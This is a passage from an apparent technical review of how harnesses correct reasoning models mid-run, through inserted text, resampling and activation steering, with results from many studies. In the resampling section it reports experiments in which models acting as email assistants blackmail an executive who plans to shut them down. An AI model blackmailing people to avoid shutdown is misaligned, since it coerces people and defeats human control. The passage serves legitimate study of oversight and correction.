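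The models did better when the researchers told them that the trace contained an irrelevant extra step and asked them to find it. GPT-OSS-120B located it 42.5% of the time and Qwen3-235B 89.5%. They almost never located a deleted or reworded step. When the inserted step was on topic but didn't follow from the reasoning before it, detection fell well below chance. A model will therefore probably not notice that a correction about the problem at hand was inserted.

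Noticing inserted reasoning is different from resisting it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) first established models' preferences on harmless questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters, then inserted reasoning that favoured the other option. For Claude Opus 4.5, they had to open a reasoning section within the visible answer. The model returned to its usual preference 48.6% of the time. When they asked it whether the earlier text was its own, its balanced accuracy was 67.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. It never disowned text it had written, so this score means it recognised about 35% of the insertions.

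Models noticed inserted text mainly when its style didn't match their own. They returned to their own preference mainly when the content of the insertion conflicted with it. They rarely mentioned an insertion unless asked. Rewriting a correction in the model's style may therefore hide its source without making the model more likely to follow it.

### Inserting a distraction

In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) devised two tests and ran them on open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their *recoverability* test takes a question the model can solve and cuts off the model's reasoning at the very start or at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its length. It then adds "Wait. Let me think" and the first fifth of the same model's reasoning about a different question. A model that simply continues the inserted reasoning will answer the wrong question.

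These runs didn't need correcting, so the test measures how well a model withstands a bad insertion. "Recovery" here means that a run that would have succeeded without the insertion still succeeds. The disruption rate in earlier sections is 100% minus the recovery rate.

The *guidability* test is closer to a good correction. It takes problems that the model solved at most once in eight attempts, starts the model's trace with the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's correct reasoning, and has the model continue from there. The score is the share of problems it then solves, which is a recovery rate in the usual sense.

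The table gives the mathematics results as percentages. The recovery figures come from 200 questions that all 15 models had solved in all eight attempts. The guidability figures come from hard problems shared by the ten models tested. The other five solved too many problems on their own to be included.

| Model | Score alone | Recovery, inserted at start | Recovery, inserted at 20% | Recovery, average of five points | Guidability |
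|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5 | 44.0 | 66.0 | 60.6 | 3.0 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 54.1 | 65.5 | 81.5 | 81.4 | 8.7 |
| DeepMath-1.5B | 54.8 | 71.5 | 94.0 | 88.0 | 3.4 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 55.3 | 61.5 | 88.0 | 82.4 | 4.1 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 59.2 | 89.0 | 95.5 | 95.2 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 97.0 | 99.5 | 98.4 | 6.1 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 64.6 | 48.5 | 77.0 | 73.5 | 6.0 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 18.0 | 29.0 | 29.3 | 8.8 |
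| OpenThinker3-7B | 72.1 | 81.5 | 87.0 | 85.6 | 9.1 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 21.0 | 70.5 | 69.8 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.1 | 71.0 | 88.5 | 85.9 | – |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5 | 53.0 | 79.5 | 79.7 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | 32.5 | 74.5 | 71.8 | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 81.1 | 68.0 | 90.5 | 87.8 | – |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 16.5 | 29.0 | 33.4 | – |

The models recovered 74.9% of the time on average, so the distraction caused about a quarter of runs that would have succeeded to fail. AM-Thinking-32B had the best mathematics score when working alone but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time. In coding, average recovery was 59.1%. Some of the difference between models may be due to the length of the distractions. Each was a fifth of what the model had written about the other question, so models that reason at length received longer ones.

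Training also affects how fragile a model is. Li and Goyal found that models trained on a fragile teacher's correct solutions become fragile too, and that reinforcement learning reduces the problem. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) trains models to continue from the openings of failed attempts.

Passages from other models did about as much damage as passages from the model itself. AM-Thinking-32B recovered 33.9% of the time from other models' passages and 33.4% of the time from its own, so an unfamiliar style can't be the main problem.

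Insertions at the start did the most harm. Averaged over the 15 models, recovery was 56% there, 77% at the 20% point and 81% at the 80% point. Li and Goyal suggest that models usually begin by restating the question, and an insertion at the start prevents this. When they kept the first paragraph of the original reasoning, average recovery from these early insertions rose to about 84%.

Their explanation is plausible, but the same change also helped at later points. For R1-Qwen-1.5B, recovery at the 20% point rose from 66% to 94%, even though a trace cut there should already have contained its first paragraph. Something else may have differed between the two experiments, in which case restating the question would not explain all of the improvement.

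### Smaller disturbances

Models recover much better from smaller edits. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the correct reasoning of nine open-weight models in seven ways, including by adding random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, a false mathematical fact or the opening of an unrelated line of thought. The models nearly always recovered in most conditions. Larger models did better, and early edits did more harm than late ones.

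Li and Goyal's test was more severe, which may explain why their result seems to contradict this one. They inserted a fifth of a whole trace about a similar problem, whereas most of von Recum and colleagues' edits affected a single step. Von Recum and colleagues also made no edits before the 10% point, and they counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of eight continuations were right, so a model could fail three times in eight on every problem and still get a perfect score.

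Recovering from irrelevant or misleading text could make the reasoning more than 200% longer. Recovery often began with an expression of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". One of the seven edits faithfully paraphrased all the reasoning so far. It introduced no errors, but it removed many of these expressions and lowered accuracy. A harness that tidies or summarises a trace while inserting a correction could lower accuracy in the same way.

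It can be hard to tell from the trace whether an insertion has had any effect. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) began models' reasoning with an arithmetic error. In one run, the error was 3 + 4 = 6. The model's reasoning concluded that the answer was $20, but its final answer was $18, which was correct. On school-level problems, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached a wrong answer in their reasoning and then gave the correct final answer in 55% to 78% of runs. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly corrected it more often, in 42.7% of runs on those problems and 81.9% on harder ones.

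Phan and colleagues attribute this to a hidden ability to detect errors. Whatever the cause, inserted text can stay in the trace without affecting the answer, so an insertion should be judged by the result of the run. An agent has less opportunity to repair an error silently, because it may have used the wrong figure in a tool call before it reaches the final answer.

### Why good guidance helped so little

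No model solved more than 9.2% of the shared mathematics problems in Li and Goyal's guidability test, even though the guidance was correct. Some of these successes may be luck, because the test includes problems that a model has already solved once in eight attempts without help. As with the critics, there is no control in which the model makes another attempt with nothing inserted.

Scores were higher on each model's own set of unsolved problems, averaging 26.7% with a maximum of 35.0%, but 18.6% of the guiding passages already contained the answer. Models sometimes rejected an answer they had been given and continued with incorrect reasoning. Guidance also appeared to work better in coding, where one model solved 47.3% of the shared problems. With the longer guiding passages, however, most models did at least as well when the harness made them answer immediately, so extra reasoning did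 not improve their results.

Foreign text isn't harmful in itself, though. When Li and Goyal gave the same kind of guidance on problems the models could always solve, success stayed between 98.1% and 99.7%. Correct guidance therefore disrupted the models less than 2% of the time, compared with about 25% for the distracting passages.

The 9.2% ceiling applies to problems that a model can almost never solve. An opening may leave most of the difficult work to the model, whose abilities haven't changed. Someone correcting an agent more often wants to fix a mistake in work that the agent could do, and neither test covers that case. Where the agent lacks the ability, a stronger model probably has to supply the whole step, not just its beginning.

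### Stops, requests to hurry, and changed instructions

Wu and colleagues tested insertions a user might really make. In their main experiments, they gave mathematics and programming problems to Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. They cut the reasoning at points from 10% to 90% of its full length. The models were answering single questions, not acting in an environment.

The simplest interruption is a hard stop, in which the harness inserts the marker that closes the reasoning. Later stops usually produced more accurate answers. After an early stop on a hard problem, models often kept reasoning in the answer, which could be ten times its normal length. Wu and colleagues call this *reasoning leakage*. In programming tasks, it often appeared as comments in the code. Forcing the answer into a fixed format made mathematical answers shorter but less accurate. A hard stop therefore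 doesn't guarantee a quick answer, and a harness that counts only the tokens inside the reasoning section will underestimate how many tokens the model used.

A request to hurry lets the model continue reasoning but asks it to finish soon. On easy problems, this saved tokens with little loss of accuracy. On hard ones, models sometimes stopped reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer, which lowered accuracy by up to 30%. Wu and colleagues call this *panic*, defined as stopping after using less than 1% of the remaining allowance. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B panicked in 27.2% of runs when the request came at the 10% point, 30.5% at 30%, 18.8% at 50%, 11.1% at 70% and 4.6% at 90%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B had a higher panic rate than the 20B model, 52.8% against 30.7%.

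In one run, GPT-OSS was working out the chance that a lottery player had won the grand prize, given that she had won a prize. It had correctly counted 115 winning draws, one of which wins the grand prize, so the chance was 1 in 115. After the request to hurry, it set up the right fraction and then simplified it to 1 in 105.

"Panic" may be a misleading name for this. The inserted text was in the first person and committed the model to finishing its reasoning and answering promptly, so a model that stops at once could simply be continuing in line with that text. A request that sets a limit, such as finishing the current calculation and checking it once, might work better, but Wu and colleagues didn't test one. Making the model reason in brief notes from the start didn't help. At the 30% point on AIME, it raised Qwen3-8B's panic rate from 3.8% to 13.1%.

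### Updates that arrive late

Of these experiments, the one that changes the instructions is the most relevant to corrections. Wu and colleagues altered each problem, let the model start on the altered version, and then inserted an update that restored the original. One original problem asks for the greatest perimeter of a triangle with two sides of 8 and a third side of whole-number length. In the altered version, the equal sides are 10, the third side must be prime, and the question asks for the smallest perimeter. The model therefore starts working towards 22, and the update changes the correct answer to 31.

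Accuracy fell by up to 60% when updates came late, probably because of how the researchers built the problems. Everything the model wrote before the update concerned the wrong version, so a late update left it with a long, coherent argument for the wrong answer. It had to work out which parts no longer applied while the whole argument was still in its context.

In many of the failures, the model questioned the update and went back to the original instructions. In one programming problem, the update raised the minimum score from 0 to 1. The model noted the change, wrote that the problem statement said otherwise, and kept going back and forth between the two. Wu and colleagues call this *self-doubt* and attribute roughly 80% of the errors after updates to it. But the model is doubting the user more than itself, since it often relies too heavily on its earlier reasoning. The doubt is understandable,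 because the update appears in the middle of the model's own reasoning and contradicts the user's original question. A general instruction at the start to expect updates didn't prevent it.

A short confirmation in the model's own voice helped considerably. The harness inserted a sentence before the update saying that the user had sent one. After the update, it added "I have verified that the update is provided by the user" and a statement that the reasoning needed to change. This removed the loss of accuracy on the two easier sets of mathematics problems but only reduced it on AIME and in programming, where updates still hurt Qwen3 especially. Qwen3-1.7B handled updates badly even on school-level problems. A paraphrase of the confirmation worked about as well, so the exact words don't seem to matter.

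The confirmation tells the model where the update came from and commits it to revising its work. The experiment doesn't show which of these matters more. Sending the update as a new user message, after closing the reasoning, worked slightly less well than the confirmation but better than inserting the update alone. Anyone using a closed model will probably have to send updates this way.

The risk is that the model hasn't verified the update. Every update in the experiment was correct and necessary, so the results don't show how often the same confirmation would lead a model to accept a false one. The agents that Mao and colleagues tested damaged finished work after false accusations, even without such a confirmation. A harness should therefore add the confirmation only after establishing that the update came from the user, who may still be wrong.

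### Whether to correct early or late

Li and Goyal found that insertions at the start did the most harm, while Wu and colleagues found that late updates led to the worst results. These findings are compatible because the two studies inserted different kinds of text. Li and Goyal inserted misleading text into sound reasoning, and a model that had already reasoned further could more easily return to its original line of thought. Wu and colleagues inserted correct updates into reasoning that answered the wrong question, so a model that had reasoned further was harder to redirect.

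In both cases, inserted text had less influence when more reasoning came before it. A correct insertion should therefore come early, when the model is most likely to follow it. But a wrong insertion is also more dangerous early on, and a monitor often has the least evidence at that point.

The traces in Wu and colleagues' experiment were unusual because they were about the wrong problem from the first line. An agent might instead make its first mistake 60% of the way through and receive the correction shortly afterwards. The correction's success then probably depends on how much reasoning relies on the mistake, rather than on how far the run has got. If so, telling the model which steps to discard should help. For example, the inserted text could read: "The user has confirmed that these dates are day-first. I assumed month-first when I grouped the invoices, so I need to redo the grouping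 and the totals. The currency conversions don't depend on it." This wording is a suggestion and would need testing.

Continuing from a late update usually takes less reasoning than starting again. Restarting at the 90% point brings the total to about 190% of a normal run, because the model discards the 90% it has already done. In programming, GPT-OSS-20B with the confirmation never used more than 110% of its original reasoning, and its accuracy was steady wherever the update came. The saving isn't worth it for a model that loses much of its accuracy after a late update.

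### Inserting text or resampling the model's own

A harness can ask the model for several versions of its next sentence and keep one that moves the reasoning in the right direction, instead of writing a correction itself. This method, called *resampling*, keeps the text on-policy because the model generates it. Macar and colleagues compared resampling with inserting sentences the model didn't generate. In their scenario, a model acting as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing him.

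The researchers generated candidate sentences at a chosen point and selected those that expressed something specific, such as doubt, an ethical concern or a wish to pause. In the best cases this eliminated blackmail. Off-policy sentences with similar meanings barely changed the outcome.

However, models ignored only some of these foreign sentences. In the text immediately around the insertion, a handwritten sentence changed the model's plan 64.7% of the time, compared with 67.4% for a resampled one. It had no visible effect 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4%. The immediate difference is much smaller than the difference in the final outcome, so many of the changes must have faded or had unhelpful results. In one run, after an inserted question about whether this was really the right approach, the model dropped its plan to use the executive's passcode and considered telling his colleagues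 about the affair instead.

When researchers later compared the two methods on DeepSeek-R1 in a blackmail scenario, they got the opposite result. Inserting prewritten text at random points reduced blackmail the most, while resampling was ineffective no matter how many attempts they allowed. Insertion still helped when the prompt already told the model to think about what was ethically right. The timing didn't have to be precise, since spacing insertions anywhere from about 3% to 12% of the trace apart gave similar results.

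The two kinds of resampling were different, however. Macar and colleagues kept sentences that expressed a meaning they wanted. In the later comparison, the harness looked for words such as "leverage" and "pressure", went back to just before them, and regenerated until they no longer appeared. A model can avoid those words and still plan blackmail. Macar and colleagues' other experiments suggest this too, since sentences that set out a plan tended to come back in different words after the researchers removed them. The insertions also differed: Macar and colleagues' figures are for single sentences, whereas the later harness could repeat its text throughout the trace.

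These results don't support the claim that on-policy text is always better. A language model continues from the text it is given, so the same sentence has the same effect whether the model or a person wrote it. Any advantage of resampling must come from finding words that fit the situation. A person who has read the trace might write equally good ones, but a stock sentence about doubt usually won't fit as well.

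Resampling also can't supply information that the model doesn't have. It might get a model to reconsider a hasty plan, because some of the model's possible next sentences already do so. But if the user has changed the minimum score from 0 to 1, resampling could produce that fact only by chance. The harness has to insert a new fact like this as text, preferably with its source and its consequences for the work so far. If the problem is a lapse in judgement, the harness can try resampling for a particular alternative, though this means generating sentences that it will throw away.

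Blackmail rates also don't show how either method would affect a run with nothing wrong in it. Repeated insertions may be especially likely to disrupt such a run, because extra text before every record easily made Qwen3-8B lose count in the ledger experiment.

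## Steering a model's internal activations during generation

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also correct it by steering, usually to strengthen or weaken a general tendency such as caution or honesty. The operator can do this without stopping the run and can choose how strong the change is. But adding the same direction at every token can't convey a specific fact, such as that the leap-year test failed, so the operator still has to send facts like that in a message.

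### How a steering vector works

Steering acts on the residual stream, the list of numbers that the model keeps for each token and updates at every layer. The list after a given layer is that layer's *activation*, written $h$. In Llama-3.1-8B, it has 4,096 entries. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a probability for every possible next token.

The standard recipe for a *steering vector* is *contrastive activation addition* (CAA):

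1. Collect pairs of examples that differ in the target behaviour, such as an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question.
2. Run the model on every example and record its activations at one layer.
3. Subtract the average activation of the negative examples from the average of the positive ones. The difference is the vector $v$, which many implementations rescale to length 1.

During generation, the software adds the vector to the activation at that layer for each token:

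$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength, and the later layers work from $h'$ instead of $h$.

The recipe assumes that the behaviour corresponds to a single direction, which is truer of some behaviours than others. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 sets of examples and found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences within individual pairs pointed the same way, and when the positive and negative activations were well separated along the vector. Anyone building a vector can check both before using it.

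Steering can also fail on many inputs even when it improves behaviour on average. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which CAA vectors pushed behaviour the wrong way on 30% to 50% of inputs.

### What happens as the strength rises

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, one for how cautious the text is and one for how formal it is. The values here are invented. On ordinary text, caution averages 3 with a standard deviation of 2, and formality averages 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The cautious examples average $(5, 5)$ and the reckless ones average $(1, 2)$. The difference is $(4, 3)$, and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit vector $v = (0.8, 0.6)$.

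The table shows where steering takes an activation that starts at the reckless average. In this example, both values are always the same number of standard deviations from their means.

| $\alpha$ | $h'$ | Standard deviations from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | −1 |
| 5 | (5, 5) | +1 |
| 10 | (9, 8) | +3 |
| 20 | (17, 14) | +7 |

A steering strength of 5 moves the activation to the cautious average, which the later layers often processed in training. At 20, the activation has a value they almost never processed, so training didn't determine how they respond to it.

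Steering toward caution also raises formality, but only because the cautious examples happened to be more formal. A strength that suits one token can also be too much for another. For example, if a token's activation is already at $(5, 5)$, a strength of 5 pushes it to $(9, 8)$.

Activations differ in size between layers and models, so a steering strength of 5 can be small relative to the activations in one place and large in another. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, therefore multiply the strength, $\alpha$, by the length of the activation. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 then always adds a vector half as long as the activation.

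### The manifold hypothesis

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, offer an explanation of why strong steering degrades text. They suppose that ordinary activations lie near a *manifold*, a region with far fewer dimensions than the whole space, and that later layers become less reliable as an activation moves away from it. For steering in one direction at strength $m$, they model this reliability as

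$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

where $m_0$ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the manifold, $L$ sets how far it can stray before reliability drops, and $p$ sets how steep the drop is. The push towards the target behaviour grows in proportion to $m$, but the model multiplies it by $D(m)$. If $m_0 = 0$, $L = 4$ and $p = 1$, for example, $m \times D(m)$ is 0.8 at a strength of 1, 1.0 at 2, 0.8 at 4 and 0.47 at 8. Beyond a certain point, extra strength weakens even the intended effect.

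To test this, Xu and colleagues took matched pairs of answers, one showing the target behaviour and one showing its opposite, and measured each answer's probability at many steering strengths. The preference for the target answer rose almost linearly at first and then levelled off. To measure whether the model could still do the task, they used the total probability of the two answers, which was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. The formula fitted these curves closely, mostly with an $R^2$ above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit.

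The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The formula has separate settings for positive and negative strengths, so a full preference curve has nine adjustable numbers, enough to fit many smooth curves. The fits also use only answer probabilities, which don't show how far an activation is from any manifold. Xu and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including that they left multi-turn reasoning largely unexplored.

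Azizi and colleagues emphasize the direction of the push more than its distance. They calculated how strongly a model's next-token loss curves as the steering vector changes in each direction. In a few "sharp" directions, a small change has a large effect that varies erratically from one input to the next. Only 1% to 5% of a CAA vector's squared length lies in these directions, but at 5%, the component in them is 22% as long as the vector itself.

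Steering with the sharp component alone shifted behaviour the wrong way on 53% (near chance) to 100% of inputs, depending on the model, task and layer. Subtracting the component from the vector improved open-ended text in all 25 conditions tested, with completions of 80 to 150 tokens. This is consistent with the manifold hypothesis, since a vector may leave the manifold faster in some directions than in others.

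### How the damage persists

Steered tokens keep affecting a run after the model has written them, partly because they become part of the context. A repeated phrase in the context makes another repetition more likely, much as earlier mistakes make further mistakes more likely in self-conditioning.

The other way to steer the model is through its *key-value cache*. In each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token: a *key*, which is used to calculate how much weight the token gets when the model processes later tokens, and a *value*, which holds the information passed on to them. Neither changes as the text grows, so the software stores both in the cache instead of recomputing them.

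Steering at layer 20, for example, alters the activations that the layers above use to compute their keys and values. These stay in the cache after steering is turned off, so later tokens still attend to them. Reprocessing the text without steering replaces the cached keys and values but doesn't change the text itself.

The two routes also affect different layers of the model. Altered cache entries directly affect only the layers above the steered one, because lower layers never use the cache entries of higher ones. Generated text enters at the first layer and affects every layer, including the activation that is steered next. Once a steered model has begun to write strangely, that activation may therefore be more unusual before each new steering step, even if the steering strength stays constant.

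Xenos and colleagues measured the effects of steering over 20 turns of conversation. They steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts, such as islands and geographical locations, in 30 conversations per method. A language model judged whether each reply expressed the concept and whether it was fluent. The table compares the averages for the first three and last three turns. Linear-AcT rescales and shifts activations in several layers, and CCS is the researchers' own method.

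| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| CCS | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |

With CAA, the concept appeared as often at the end as at the start, but the replies had collapsed into repetition. The prompted model stayed fluent but gradually dropped the concept. For an agent, forgetting a correction is usually less serious than getting stuck in a loop, which stops it from working.

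CCS is meant to remove incidental differences, like formality in the invented example, from the vector. It takes the difference between the target examples' average activation and the average across many concepts, then keeps only the part in directions where activations vary more for the target concept than for other concepts. In a separate test where about 90% of the examples came from one topic, a vector without this filtering lost 46% of its score, while CCS lost 12%.

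The 20-turn test probably understates how well CAA can work. Only 65% of CAA's replies were fluent at the start, which suggests the steering strength was already too high. The researchers also chose each method's settings based on the first reply alone. The model always picked the most likely token and had no repetition penalty, both of which encourage loops.

The test can't show how much of the decline came through the cache and how much through the text. Rebuilding the cache without steering before each turn would help separate the two. Each reply was also limited to 300 tokens, so a conversation contained at most 6,000 generated tokens. Even CCS lost 15 points of fluency over that length, which is a concern for an agent that runs for hundreds of steps.

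### Steering only the tokens that need it

Many tokens already fit the desired behaviour, and pushing them further mainly does damage. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, compared ways of choosing which tokens to steer while keeping the vector and the strength the same. Their simpler rule steers the tokens whose activations are least aligned with the target. The other works more like a thermostat, steering each token with probability

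$$p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar{e}_t$$

limited to between 0 and 1. Here $e_t$ is how far the current activation falls short of the desired alignment, and $\bar{e}_t$ is a running average of recent shortfalls. The constants $\kappa_p$ and $\kappa_i$ set how strongly the rule responds to each, and $p_0$ keeps the overall share of steered tokens near a chosen budget. A long drift therefore attracts more steering than a single stray token.

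The researchers steered the small model Gemma 2 2B away from toxic language while it answered ordinary instructions. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and lower values usually mean more fluent text. The repetition score tracks repeated three-token sequences.

| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 0.01 |
| All | 41.2 | 0.09 |
| A random half | 30.2 | 0.04 |
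| The least aligned half | 24.5 | 0.02 |
| Half, chosen by the thermostat rule | 23.9 | 0.01 |

Both methods steered about half the tokens, but random selection raised perplexity by 7.2 points, while the thermostat rule raised it by 0.9. The thermostat rule also kept 89% to 92% of the shift that came from steering every token when the researchers steered two models towards fear or sadness.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) also varies the size of the push. Its *projection-aware* methods measure how far an activation already lies along the steering direction, called its *projection*. In the invented example, the reckless average has a projection of 2, the cautious average 7, and the boundary between the two groups is 4.5. One method moves every activation below the boundary to a target value, here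 7. The other moves each of them as far above the boundary as it was below. Both leave activations above the boundary unchanged.

| Starting projection | Uniform steering, $\alpha = 5$ | Move to target | Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 7 | 12 | 7 | 7 |

Herbster and colleagues tested these methods on Llama-3.3-70B under system prompts that told it to be dishonest or dismissive. Uniform steering and both projection-aware methods largely restored honesty and compassion. Over conversations of 5 turns for honesty and 10 for compassion, uniform steering produced the most repetition, and reflection produced the least. Uniform steering also lowered scores on three tests of general ability, while reflection mostly preserved them.

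Moving activations to a target also lowered those scores when the goal was honesty. Many activations from neutral text lay near or below the boundary, so the method steered passages that needed no correction. These unnecessary corrections are like a monitor's false alarms, and checking the boundary on the agent's ordinary work would reveal them.

*Angular steering* rotates an activation instead of adding to it, so its length never changes. Rotation therefore can't take $(1, 2)$ out to $(17, 14)$, but it also can't reach the cautious average of $(5, 5)$, which is about three times as long as $(1, 2)$. In Xenos and colleagues' tests, angular steering raised Qwen3-8B's score for expressing a chosen emotion only from 19.7 to 22.3 out of 100, while CAA reached 61.9. Xenos and colleagues developed a competing method, however, and may not have found the best settings for angular steering.

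Keeping the length fixed isn't enough to prevent damage. Eshraghi and colleagues kept it fixed in all their steered runs and also penalized repetition, but steering every token still raised perplexity from 23.0 to 41.2.

### Side effects on other behaviour

A steered model can stay fluent and still get worse at tasks. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, covering language quality, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, safety and truthfulness. Side effects generally grew with steering strength. No activation method expressed the target concept more strongly than a prompt without also doing more damage, averaged across eleven kinds of side effect.

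Steering can make a model express a concept more strongly than a prompt can, but it can also make answers less relevant. The strongest method in the comparison, A-PSR, learns both a steering direction and how strongly to apply it at each token. On the smaller model, it raised concept expression by 1.31 points on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.96 for the prompt. It also reduced the answers' relevance to their instructions by 0.48 points, compared with 0.11 for the prompt.

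Weak steering sometimes improved measures it was not meant to affect. These gains disappeared or turned into losses when the researchers reversed the vector, so they came from the vector's direction rather than from any small disturbance. A weak vector may therefore help an agent for reasons unrelated to the behavior it is labeled with.

Side effects tended to grow when the prompts differed from those used to build the vector. With a simple difference-of-means vector on the smaller model, switching from English prompts to four other languages left the gain in concept expression unchanged at 0.31, but increased the loss of relevance from 0.27 to 0.61 points and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. An agent's context, full of file listings and error messages, may differ from the short questions typically used to build a vector at least as much as the non-English prompts did, though the losses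 may not be the same.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours affected the model's scores on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The typical effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Most of the variation followed one pattern, in which a vector made the model either more elaborate and enterprising or more terse. Steering an agent to be brief may therefore also make it take less initiative.

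These side effects aren't always symmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The angle between the two vectors can't reveal this asymmetry, since it is the same whichever one the operator applies. Ong and colleagues use only unsteered text to predict how a steering vector's effect will spread through the layers. Their predictions got the direction of the larger side effects right 68% to 78% of the time, which is accurate enough to help decide what to test but not to replace testing.

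### When the model resists

Some models partly recover while they are still being steered. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models for explanations, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards unrelated topics. They set the steering strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly started again in 7.4% of its responses, and in 3.8% of all its responses the new attempt was better. The other four models did this less than 1% of the time. Without steering, none of the 7,892 responses contained a restart.

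In one case, a vector for body positions led Llama to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. The model then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, which still contained a stray reference to Snell's law of optics.

Reading off-topic text is apparently enough to make the model restart, even when there is no steering to sense. When the researchers gave an *unsteered* Llama the off-topic openings, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. In the matching steered runs, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts succeeded. Continued steering makes restarts rarer and less likely to succeed.

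The text after the restart is harder to explain. The researchers scored the text that followed 447 recoveries under continued steering, and it averaged 54.5. Steered text with no helpful opening averaged 8.7, and steered text that followed an on-topic opening of the same length averaged 30.4. Good recent context therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the wording of the model's own correction, or some internal mechanism, may explain the rest. Selection may also contribute, because they chose natural recoveries that had succeeded but didn't select the comparison texts for success. Some evidence does support an internal mechanism. Switching off 26 internal features linked to self-correction cut successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features did not reduce them.

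McKenzie and colleagues warn that the same ability could undo a beneficial correction, since a model cannot distinguish helpful from harmful steering, but they did not test this. A vector that makes an agent more careful would rarely send it off topic, so it might cause fewer restarts than a vector for body positions. But the agent could still treat its new hesitation as a departure from the plan in its context and return to that plan.

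Instructions can make a model resist steering much more often. When the prompt told Llama to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% and successful restarts from 3.8% to 14.8%. An agent's system prompt could easily include similar instructions, so a test of steering should use the agent's real prompt.

### Using steering on an agent

Most of this evidence comes from answers of a few hundred tokens or fewer, and the longest conversations had 20 turns. None of these experiments measured a recovery or disruption rate for an agent doing ordinary work with tools. The closest is a test by Herbster and colleagues in the social deduction game Among Us, where agents playing impostors lie to the rest of the crew. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and 80% with reflection.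 The effect clearly lasted through a multi-agent game, but the win rate alone doesn't show whether steering made the impostors honest or just worse at playing.

A developer could make a steering vector from records of human interventions by averaging an agent's activations just before people stepped in and subtracting the average for steps they let pass. The developer would then steer the agent in the opposite direction. But people probably intervene more often in long runs and on hard tasks, so the vector could represent length or difficulty. The planted-topic experiment by Xenos and colleagues shows how much such an imbalance can matter. Even if the vector predicted interventions well, the developer would still need to test whether steering with it improves the agent's work.

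Because steering leaves traces, it may be safer to apply it only while the agent writes its next plan, and then turn it off. None of the studies tested this. For any schedule, a reasonable way to choose the strength is:

1. Express the strength as a fraction of the activation's length.
2. Find the highest usable setting. Ong and colleagues use the widest range in which the text doesn't degenerate, while Herbster and colleagues require at least 90% of the coherence of a well-behaved unsteered model.
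3. Below that limit, try a few strengths on complete tasks, with steered and unsteered runs branching from the same states. The first reply is a poor guide to the twentieth.
4. Include a random vector of the same size and a prompt that asks for the same behaviour. If the prompt does as well, it is the better choice.
5. Keep the weakest strength that gives a reliable net gain, and confirm it on new tasks.

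During a run, the harness can check for collapse by counting how many four-word sequences in each new step have already appeared in earlier steps. Some repetition is normal and increases as the history grows, so the harness should compare the count with those from unsteered runs of the same length. Repeated tool calls and invalid arguments are also signs of collapse.

An unsteered copy of the model can also score how surprising the new text is. This catches garbled text but can miss loops, because repeated text is easy to predict. It works best alongside the repetition count.

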